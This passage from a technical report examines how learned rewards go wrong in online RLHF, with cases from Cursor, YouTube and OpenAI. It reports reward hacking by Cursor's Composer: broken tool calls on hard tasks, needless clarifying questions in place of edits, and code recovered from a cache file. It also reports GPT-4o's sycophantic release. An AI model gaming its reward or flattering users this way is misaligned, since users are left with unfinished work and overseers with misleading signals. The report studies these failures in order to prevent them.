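| Random errors only | 37% | 5% |
| Labels also overrate the worse suggestion by 0.2 | 63% | 95% |

In the second row, the small updates average out the noise but not the bias, so the policy moves in the wrong direction almost every time.

The small updates also use 25 times as many labels. If the company divided one batch of labels among them, each estimate would be five times noisier and the advantage would disappear. Small updates help because they give fresh labels time to correct the errors, but they only delay the harm if those labels share the bias.

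Companies often refit the reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the first round's errors carry into every later estimate. If each estimate is the average of the rounds up to that point, the noise in the sum after 25 updates is 6.8σ instead of 5σ. The noise still grows roughly as the square root of the number of updates.

### Recovering from an earlier mistake

Since the sum includes every old estimate, correcting the reward model does not immediately undo what the policy learned from it. In the earlier example of three answers, one update with β = 0.2 raised the worthless third answer from 0.1% to 56%. Suppose users reject that answer, and the refitted reward model now scores all three correctly. The next update can start from the current policy or from the original one:

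| Starting point of the corrected update | Probability of the third answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 4.5% | 0.649 |
| Original policy | 0.006% | 0.625 |

Restarting almost eliminates the bad third answer, but it also discards what the policy correctly learned about the other two from the first update. A second corrected update from the current policy would lower the third answer's probability to 0.15%.

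This calculation assumes that each update reaches the exact optimum. Real training can do much worse, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* shows in simulations. The simulations covered four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

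When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety: after long training, a policy gives nearly the same answers every time, so its samples contain few better alternatives to reinforce. They also tried starting each round from parameters partway between those at the start and end of the previous round. This improved the average steadily but did not fix the worst runs, and neither approach matched restarting from the original policy.

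In the simulations, training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from the original. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also worked much better than the first round, which used the same number, so the improvement probably came partly from labelling a more recent policy's responses. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold scores became negative, while the fourth round's stayed positive however the data were combined.

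Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could move hundreds of nats. In a product with a tighter limit, the choice between these methods would probably matter less.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful than combining the comparisons they were trained on. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the mean or minimum score worked nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

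### Updating both models after every batch

Asghari and colleagues tested much more frequent updates on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a simulated rater built from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained the model on 200,000 prompts and measured how often the rater preferred its answers to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

In the online version, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the rater chooses between two of the responses to each prompt. The algorithm updates the reward model with these choices, then uses the new scores to update the policy. A further version, called information-directed exploration, selects which two responses to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model and picks the pair on which their predictions differ most. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of a text, for instance, it would compare "positive" with "neutral"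 rather than with "positive sentiment". In a live product, this would mean deliberately showing users some responses of uncertain quality.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion in offline training. This is much weaker evidence, because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as the offline run used.

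During online training, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal the policy receives. Before the nudge, the signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted chance that the response beats the other one in its pair. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so a response with p = 0.7 gets +0.2 and the other response gets −0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

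The nudge weakens the signals that lower a response's probability. That may be why it works, since Qi and colleagues traced collapse in their maths experiments to a few large reductions in probability. The algorithm also has a KL penalty, but this doesn't cap the policy's total change because its reference is a moving average of the policy's own parameters.

The simulated rater suits this method. It turns its scores into probabilities and uses them to draw each choice at random, so the noise in its labels is independent and averages out. It also judges the final answers. The result is good evidence that frequent updates reduce the number of labels needed, but, like the experiments with gold models, it can't show what happens when the labels are biased.

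### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Fresh labels cost money and slow checks may take weeks, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose reusing old labels. They note that a reward model is usually too simple to be right about every response. Training makes it as accurate as possible on the responses in its data. Even with unlimited labels for the original policy's responses, the reward model that fits them best may fit a later policy's responses poorly.

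Suppose the true reward of a completion rises with its length up to 20 lines and then falls, but the reward model can learn only a linear function of length. If most of the labelled completions have 5 to 15 lines, the best fit slopes upwards, and the policy learns to write longer and longer code. Once it typically writes 25 lines, a downward slope would be more accurate.

The method gives more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. If a₁ and a₂ are the two responses in a comparison, π₁ is the original policy and π is the current one, the weight is

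w = [π(a₁) / π₁(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / π₁(a₂)]

The correction to the reward model's loss is the same kind that the surrogate objective makes for the policy. Ideally, the developers would refit the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too much computation, so they refit it at intervals. Ackermann and colleagues report that refitting with this correction gave a better final policy than standard PPO and several other methods on summarisation and chatbot data.

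However, the weights become very uneven as the policy changes. If an update makes every token in two 200-token responses 1% more probable, the weight of that comparison is about 53. The researchers' bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight, and one of its two terms shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rose from 1 to about 53, keeping that term unchanged would require nearly 2,900 times as many comparisons.

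The robot controller with normally distributed commands is a less extreme case. With 10,000 comparisons, a standard measure of effective sample size falls to about 1,350 when the policy is 0.5 nats from the original, and to 3 at 2 nats. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the estimate less noisy but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. Limiting the policy's total change also helps, because it keeps the old labels useful.

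The correction does not fix biased labels. If developers overrate long completions, the reweighted model learns that preference more accurately. The formula also assumes that people would make the same choice today as when they labelled the pair. The probability of that choice cancels out because it appears in both the old and new distributions, but it wouldn't cancel if users' preferences had changed.

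### Does cautious training before release backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that starts close to its reference model is less safe when it later learns online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version online on maths problems. The learned reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

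To measure damage, the researchers divided each reward by its size at the start of online training and subtracted the true reward from the learned one. They then added up this gap over the run, counting only the times when it was positive:

| DPO coefficient β | Total damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

The damage rises with β, but the paper reports only three results and no error bars. Three numbers fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the ranking cannot support the paper's p-value below 0.05.

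The measure itself is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, which means the true reward had risen more than the learned one, each relative to its starting value. This is the opposite of the paper's interpretation. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. This could happen if the first measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, and a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to produce a gap that large.

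Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied and the reward models easier to exploit. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy, a measure of variety, before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof is meant to support the claim about variety, but it implies that entropy rises with β. The coefficient of the online KL penalty also rose with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

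The experiment's reward models were trained on general preference data but scored answers to maths problems, so their scores could be unreliable even for a policy that hadn't changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cautious training causes reward hacking.

### Learning from the next message

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a system for training a personal assistant while someone uses it. It has no separate stage for collecting labels. When the user replies, a second language model, the judge, reads the assistant's last response and the reply, and scores the response:

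- +1 if the user says thanks, moves on or otherwise seems satisfied
- −1 if the user asks for a correction, repeats the request or wants something changed
- 0 if the reply is ambiguous

The judge can vote several times, in which case the majority decides. Because there is only one response to each message, the system uses the score directly as the advantage.

A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also contains advice. The judge turns it into a short hint, which the system adds to the original prompt. The system then calculates which tokens the hint would have made the model more likely to produce, and training moves the policy towards those tokens. The judge writes up to three candidate hints, and the system chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least.

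The system updates the policy after every 16 samples, using two clips. It clips probability ratios at 0.8 and 1.28, as Clip-Higher does. It also clips the difference between a token's log-probability with and without the hint to between −1 and 1. If the hint makes a token 1,000 times more probable, the difference is 6.9, but the system treats it as 1, as if the token had become only 2.7 times more probable. This second clip limits how strongly a hint can influence the update, but neither clip limits the total change in the policy.

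Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, all played by a 32-billion-parameter model. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done". The test counted how many sessions it took until the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials:

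| Method | Users share one model | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee store information about the user and leave the model unchanged. They were almost exactly as quick as training a separate model for each user. Training was faster only when the users shared a model. No user wanted something that another disliked on the same task, which may be why sharing helped.

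These preferences are also easy to recognise from the surface of the text. In one example, training changed the teacher's comment from "Correct answer: 189 hours." to several sentences of praise with five emojis. The new comment meets the teacher's criterion, but the experiment did not test whether such comments help a student.

The evidence that the gap clip stabilises training comes from a different experiment, in which a model solved maths problems with tools and the clip was looser, at −2 to 2. Responses grew longer during training, and some reached the length limit before they were complete. By the end, 20% of responses were incomplete with the gap clip, compared with 50% without it.

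The published algorithm updates only the policy, so any systematic error by the judge affects every update. The judge's instructions count any request for a change against the previous response. If a user gets exactly what they asked for and then changes their mind, the assistant would learn that its response was bad. A user who gives up and leaves sends no next message, so the last response may never receive a score.

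Small batches also give individual users a lot of influence. If one person supplies four of the 16 samples, a quarter of the update comes from them. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model, and say real deployment would need stronger data filtering.

### When users' preferences change

The simulated raters in these studies have fixed preferences. Real users might prefer detailed explanations while learning a new library and short answers once they know it. Some of the choices that worked best in the simulations would then make the system slower to adjust to the change.

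Pooling all the labels makes a reward model slow to reflect a change in users' preferences. Suppose users preferred detailed answers by 0.2 for ten rounds, then preferred short ones by 0.2, with the same number of labels in each round. Two rounds after the change, a reward model that averages all the data still favours detailed answers by 0.13, and it will take another eight rounds to reach zero. Using only recent labels would reveal the change sooner but make the estimates noisier.

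The policy lags behind a change in preference even if the reward model reflects the change at once. A policy penalised only for distance from its previous version has accumulated ten estimates in favour of detailed answers, so it needs ten opposite updates to return to where it started. A penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy gradually reduces the weight of old estimates. With the coefficients used earlier (0.5 for the fixed reference and 1 for the previous policy), an estimate loses a third of its remaining weight at each later update. A policy that had settled under the old preference would then favour short answers after two updates.

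A smaller radius slows the policy's response to both noise and real changes in preferences. A radius chosen when preferences were stable may therefore be too small after they change, although a larger one would let a biased reward do harm sooner.

### When the policy shapes its own labels

The policy can also cause the change, because users react to what it shows them and their reactions become the next labels. An appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* connects this loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions affect the data they later learn from. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it, collecting new data and refitting gives the same reward model.

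Repeated refitting is guaranteed to approach such a point only under some conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. According to the appendix, PPO may violate this condition, because a slight change in the scores can lead to a very different policy. A strong KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy makes the learned policy less sensitive to such changes. If the gap between two actions' learned rewards grows by 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of choosing the higher-reward action grow by a factor of 1.65 with a penalty weight of β = 0.2, but only 1.11 with β = 1.

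Stability doesn't make the reward right, however. Suppose developers accept short completions 30% of the time, but their acceptance of long ones depends on habit. It is 20% plus half the share of suggestions that are long. The company refits the reward model perfectly after each update and uses β = 0.1, measured from the previous policy. The share of long completions then depends on where it started:

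| Updates | Starting at 15% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 41% |
| 3 | 5% | 67% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% |

The threshold is 20%, where developers accept short and long completions equally often. In both columns the reward model predicts acceptance correctly in every round, so comparing its predictions with new labels would show no errors. But if 30% of short completions and 20% of long ones still work a month later, as in the first example, the true reward in the second column falls from 0.275 to 0.204.

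Smaller steps slow this down but don't change the outcome. With β = 0.2, the share that starts at 25% takes seven updates rather than four to pass 95%. If the company instead measures the penalty only from the original policy and fully optimises against it in each round, the share settles at 26% with β = 0.5 and at 93% with β = 0.1.

The loop also reduces the evidence that could reverse it. When 96% of suggestions are long, a log of 1,000 suggestions contains only about 40 short ones. If developers began to prefer short completions again, the company would have few labels with which to detect the change.

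## What has happened when deployed products learned from their users?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users, so the researchers could measure the true reward. Companies that train on real users usually can't, and their own posts and papers are almost the only record of what happened. None of the accounts below gives the distance a policy moved in an update, so they are better evidence about rewards than about trust regions.

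### YouTube and later recommenders

YouTube trained a video recommender on logged user responses with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes logged actions more probable in proportion to their reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from that work that shows why old logs need a correction. Each of ten items, numbered i = 1 to 10, has a reward of i. The behaviour policy μ shows item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so the worst items appear most often.

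Without a correction, training maximises Σ μ(a) r(a) ln π(a), and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to μ(a) r(a). The old policy's habits therefore carry over into the new one:

| | Old policy | Trained without correction | Trained with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of item 1 | 18% | 4.5% | Near 0 |
| Probability of item 5 | 11% | 14% | Near 0 |
| Probability of item 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | Near 100% |
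| Average reward | 4.0 | 5.5 | Near 10 |

The correction multiplies each logged item's contribution by the probability ratio π/μ, as the surrogate objective does. The old policy showed item 10 one time in 55, so its ratio can reach 55, and a small log would give a very noisy estimate.

YouTube's developers started without a correction, then added this one and later adapted it to pages that show several videos at once. Watch time changed by less than 1% in the live tests. According to the survey, the gains should not be added together, because each stage became the control for the next, and no test replaced the whole recommender. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from single recommendations to whole sessions.

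The other way to deal with an old log is to use fresh data. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Reinforcement learning updates the system every day, using a reward based on how often users click. In a ten-day A/B test, which serves two versions to different users at the same time, the daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. Clicks were also the reward, so this result shows that the training worked as intended but not that shoppers were better off. In a thirty-day test, the complete system raised orders by 10.31%, but that test did not isolate the effect of the daily updates.

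A higher learned reward doesn't always change what users do. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests of recommenders trained with a reward model. The first method improved some of the reward model's scores offline, but in a two-week test it had no statistically significant effect on the main engagement measures. The second method limits reinforcement learning to examples where the reward model seems reliable. In its eight-day test, users saw and clicked on a wider range of product categories. The tests ran at different times with different controls, so their results aren't directly comparable.

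*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with its own method, GBPO. GBPO makes policy updates more stable but treats the reward as given and can't guarantee that it matches what users value.

### Cursor Tab: a reward that comes straight from users

Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that suggests the developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor wanted the model to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

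One solution is to train a second model to predict acceptance and hide any suggestion with a low score. Jain cites an outside analysis from 2022 which found that GitHub Copilot had a filter of this kind, with 11 inputs and a cut-off of 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to help. The post illustrates the idea with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion
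- −0.25 if the developer rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only above that threshold. More generally, rewards of 1 − c and −c set the threshold at c. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. The company has not published the formula.

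Tab's training uses a plain policy gradient, which is correct on average only if the data comes from the policy being updated. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users to collect the next batch, and one cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain mentions no clipping, KL penalty or other limit on the size of an update. Short cycles keep the data fresh but also let changes add up quickly. In the earlier robot example, twenty updates of 0.01 nats added up to 4 nats, and Cursor would complete twenty updates in less than two days.

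Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. It gives no starting rate, test length or margin of error. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the three illustrative rewards would give:

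| | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 30 | 70 | 5.0 |
| New model | 79 | 30 | 49 | 10.6 |

Tab's reward comes from developers' reactions to suggestions they have seen, rather than from a learned reward model's estimates. The policy therefore can't benefit from a reward model's mistaken guess about a suggestion that nobody has tried. Individual reactions are noisy, but random noise averages out over millions of requests.

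An observed reward can still be the wrong one. In the first example of this report, developers accepted 30% of short completions and 50% of long ones, but fewer of the long ones still worked a month later. Under Cursor's illustrative rewards, the short completions would average 0.05 and the long ones 0.25, so training would favour the long ones even with perfect data.

Rewarding acceptance can also favour suggestions that are too small to be useful. If developers accept a closing bracket 90% of the time and a complete function 50% of the time, the bracket earns an average reward of 0.65 and the function 0.25. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also reports how many characters developers accept and keep, which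 it says rose by 20% with a newer model. Cursor's adjustment for size may address the same problem.

When Tab makes no suggestion, it also collects no evidence about what the developer would have accepted, so it could be slow to learn that developers had begun to want suggestions where it had almost stopped making them.

### Cursor Composer: live training and two exploits

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains it on real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

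This keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops improving the objective. Fresh data helps with that, but it can't show that the reward itself is wrong.

Cursor reports these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
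| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

In the earlier example, the true reward was whether code still worked after a month, and the first measure is closer to that than acceptance is. But Cursor doesn't say how long an edit had to last, how many users took part, or how uncertain the results are. It also doesn't say whether these measures were part of the reward. If they were, the test confirms that training improved the measures it was meant to improve, but is weaker evidence that users were better served.

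During this work, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. The average training signal is then:

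| What Composer does | Task with an 80% chance of success | Task with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Makes a broken call, which Cursor discards | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a broken call, which Cursor counts as a failure | −1 | −1 |

On the harder task, a broken call that is discarded is better than a genuine attempt. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the policy gradient can produce them without any intent. Training makes genuine attempts at hard tasks less probable, and because the probabilities add to 1, broken calls become more probable even though none received a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

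A discarded example in Composer gets zero reward, which works like the zero Tab gets for showing nothing. Cursor chose Tab's zero so that the model would stay silent when it was probably wrong, but the same incentive arose in Composer by accident and left users with unfinished tasks.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the incentive to ask should disappear when an edit is likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept this from happening, so the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not stepped in.

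Cursor doesn't explain the quirk. One possible cause is a reward that scores each edit relative to the average edit but always gives questions zero. Suppose three equally common kinds of edit have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the weakest kind scores −0.3 and questions replace it. The average of the remaining edits is now 0.65, so the middle kind scores −0.15 and questions start to replace it too. Each time the weakest edits disappear, the average rises for the others. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stop it.

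Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their tasks done and will object if they aren't. But these objections help only if the reward reflects them. Cursor had discarded the sessions with broken calls, and its reward did not penalise Composer enough for failing to make edits it should have made.

A smaller trust-region radius would only have slowed both exploits, and a penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy could at most have capped them. Cursor removed the incentives by changing the data in one case and the reward in the other.

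### Which limits does Composer's training use?

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about an earlier stage, in which the model trains on simulated coding sessions. Composer attempts each task several times, and a policy-gradient method compares the attempts, as in GRPO. The model trains on each prompt only once. Cursor does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour between equally correct attempts.

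Cursor's objective includes a KL penalty but estimates it differently from GRPO. If u is a token's probability under the comparison policy divided by its probability under the new one, GRPO uses u − ln u − 1, while Cursor uses −ln u. Both estimates average to the true KL divergence on data from the new policy.

The two estimates differ most when the policies are far apart. If u is 1,000, GRPO's estimate is 992 and Cursor's is −6.9. A few such tokens could make GRPO's average extremely noisy, which is why Cursor avoids GRPO's estimate.

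The technical report does not give the penalty's coefficient and describes no clipping. It also does not specify which policy the penalty measures distance from, so it is unclear whether the penalty limits one update or the total change. To keep training stable, Cursor mainly tries to keep the data as close to on-policy as possible. It sends new parameters to the serving machines even in the middle of a response. It also makes the training program reuse most of the serving program's choices of subnetwork for each token, to reduce the mismatch between the two programs.

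Training on live use probably needs a different update rule from training in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs the model during training, points out that a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, while a real user provides only one attempt. He was speaking on *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says in the same interview that live training is fully on-policy and takes "very large steps". He probably means that each update uses a lot of data, since Jackson and colleagues say that the noisy reward requires large batches. If he means that each update moves the policy a long way, the size of that change matters more, but Cursor has published no measurement of it. He declined to describe the reward signal when the interviewer asked about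 it.

Cursor's next model, released in May 2026, adds another KL term. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the developers insert a hint where the model made a mistake, then train the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gives with the hint. OpenClaw-RL learns from users' corrections in a similar way. Cursor's added KL term pulls the model towards new behaviour, so its presence does not mean the policy stays close to an earlier version.

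The announcement also reports new exploits in simulated training. In one task, Composer had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this exploit with automated monitoring. The announcement does not mention live training, so it doesn't show whether the five-hour cycle continued with the new model.

### GPT-4o: when users liked the wrong change

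Unlike Cursor, which updates its model in a continuous cycle, OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT in separate releases. In April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o whose answers were much more sycophantic, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

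OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

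A small change in weights can be enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer and users' ratings favour a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward from user ratings | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Combined, with 20% weight on ratings | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Combined, with 40% weight on ratings | 0.48 | 0.52 |

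Neither reward changes between the last two rows. The combined reward now favours flattery only because the ratings have more weight. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI released the update after its offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If users give higher ratings to agreeable answers, those ratings will bias both the training and the test toward such answers.

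Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no specific test for it before release. It decided to trust the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

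In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, so it can miss harm that appears only after many conversations. In the later account, OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

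OpenAI does not say how far the updated policy had moved from the previous one or whether training included a KL penalty, so it is unclear from this case whether a tighter limit would have helped. If the combined reward favoured ordinary flattery, as in the last row of the table, a tighter limit would only have reduced the harm. If the reward overrated only extreme flattery, the limit could have prevented most of the harm.

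## How can an operator choose the limit and decide when to roll back?

The right limit depends on errors in the learned reward that the operator can't see, so no formula can give it in advance. An operator can start with a cautious limit, check whether each policy change brings the gain predicted in training, and adjust the limit accordingly. These checks need fresh evidence about the true reward, so the number of labels a company can afford largely determines how fast it can safely change its policy.

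### Comparing the actual gain with the predicted gain

Trust-region methods in numerical optimisation already work this way. The optimiser builds a simple approximation of the function it has to improve, takes the best step within the radius, and then calculates

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

A ratio near 1 means the approximation is accurate at that distance. A simple rule is to halve the radius if the ratio is below 0.25, double it if the ratio is above 0.75, and otherwise leave it unchanged. *A consistently adaptive trust-region method* (2024) notes that such rules converge slowly on some specially constructed functions and adjusts the predicted improvement to avoid this.

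Policy methods usually don't compare the actual gain with the predicted one. TRPO's line search only checks the surrogate, and PPO's adaptive penalty responds to how far the policy moved, so neither measures the true reward. Suppose a company expects an update to raise the share of suggestions that still work after a month by 0.10, but fresh checks show a gain of 0.02. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.2, so the company should shrink the radius and inspect the learned reward.

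What happens to the ratio at a smaller radius helps to identify the problem. The earlier examples behave very differently:

| Update | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, β = 0.2 | 0.867 | −0.241 | −0.28 |
| Three answers, β = 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| Three answers, β = 1 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| Two completions, moving 0.2 of probability | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
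| Two completions, moving 0.1 of probability | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Smaller steps bring the ratio closer to 1 with three answers but make no difference with two. If the ratio stays low after the radius shrinks, the company should stop training and correct the reward.

### How many labels the test needs

The ratio is very noisy when the predicted gain is small. Suppose 30% of suggestions still work after a month, and the company checks 1,000 suggestions from each version. The measured gain then has a standard error of about 0.02. If a predicted gain of 0.10 is exactly right, the ratio has a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling below 0.25. With a predicted gain of 0.01, that chance rises to 36%. The company would then often halve the radius even though the prediction was right, which would make the next predicted gain smaller and the next ratio noisier.

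*Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) calls the comparison impractical in reinforcement learning because noise can drive the radius towards zero even when the predictions are good. It bases the radius on the size of the optimiser's proposed step instead. Other methods keep the comparison. *Reinforced Model Predictive Control via Trust-Region Quasi-Newton Policy Optimization* (2024) adjusts the radius using the measured cost of each episode, and *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) uses the ratio both to accept steps and to set the radius. A company that waits a month for its true reward can't make the comparison after every update, but it can test several updates together. Ten updates with predicted gains of 0.01 each add up to about 0.10, which 1,000 checks per version can test.

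Direct comparisons between two versions also need large samples. Suppose people prefer the new version's answer 53% of the time:

| Comparisons | 95% interval around a measured 53% | Chance that a version with a true rate of 53% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 48% to 58% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% to 56% | 60% |
| 2,500 | 51% to 55% | 91% |

The last column assumes a one-sided test that would pass a new version 5% of the time if it were only as good as the old one. With 400 comparisons, the company would reject two out of three updates that were really this good. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that existing safety tests often have too little statistical power and so trigger a return to the old policy too often. Their method uses a more powerful test and can consider several candidate policies, while keeping the chance of adopting a worse policy at a chosen level.

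These figures also assume that the comparisons are independent. If 250 people each make ten comparisons, and choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the 2,500 comparisons provide only about as much information as 900 independent ones.

### Accepting an update only if it is probably no worse

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turn such a test into a rule for releasing a policy. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the old policy's average return, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

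1. Put a fifth of the logged data in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average return.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The test set has to be separate from the training data because a search through many policies tends to find one that did well on the training data by luck. The algorithm can evaluate a candidate policy without running it by reweighting the logged data with probability ratios.

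When data is scarce, the algorithm also chooses a distance limit. It mixes the old policy with a new one, giving the new one a weight of α. If the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. To choose α, the algorithm repeatedly selects a policy using part of the training set and evaluates it on the rest.

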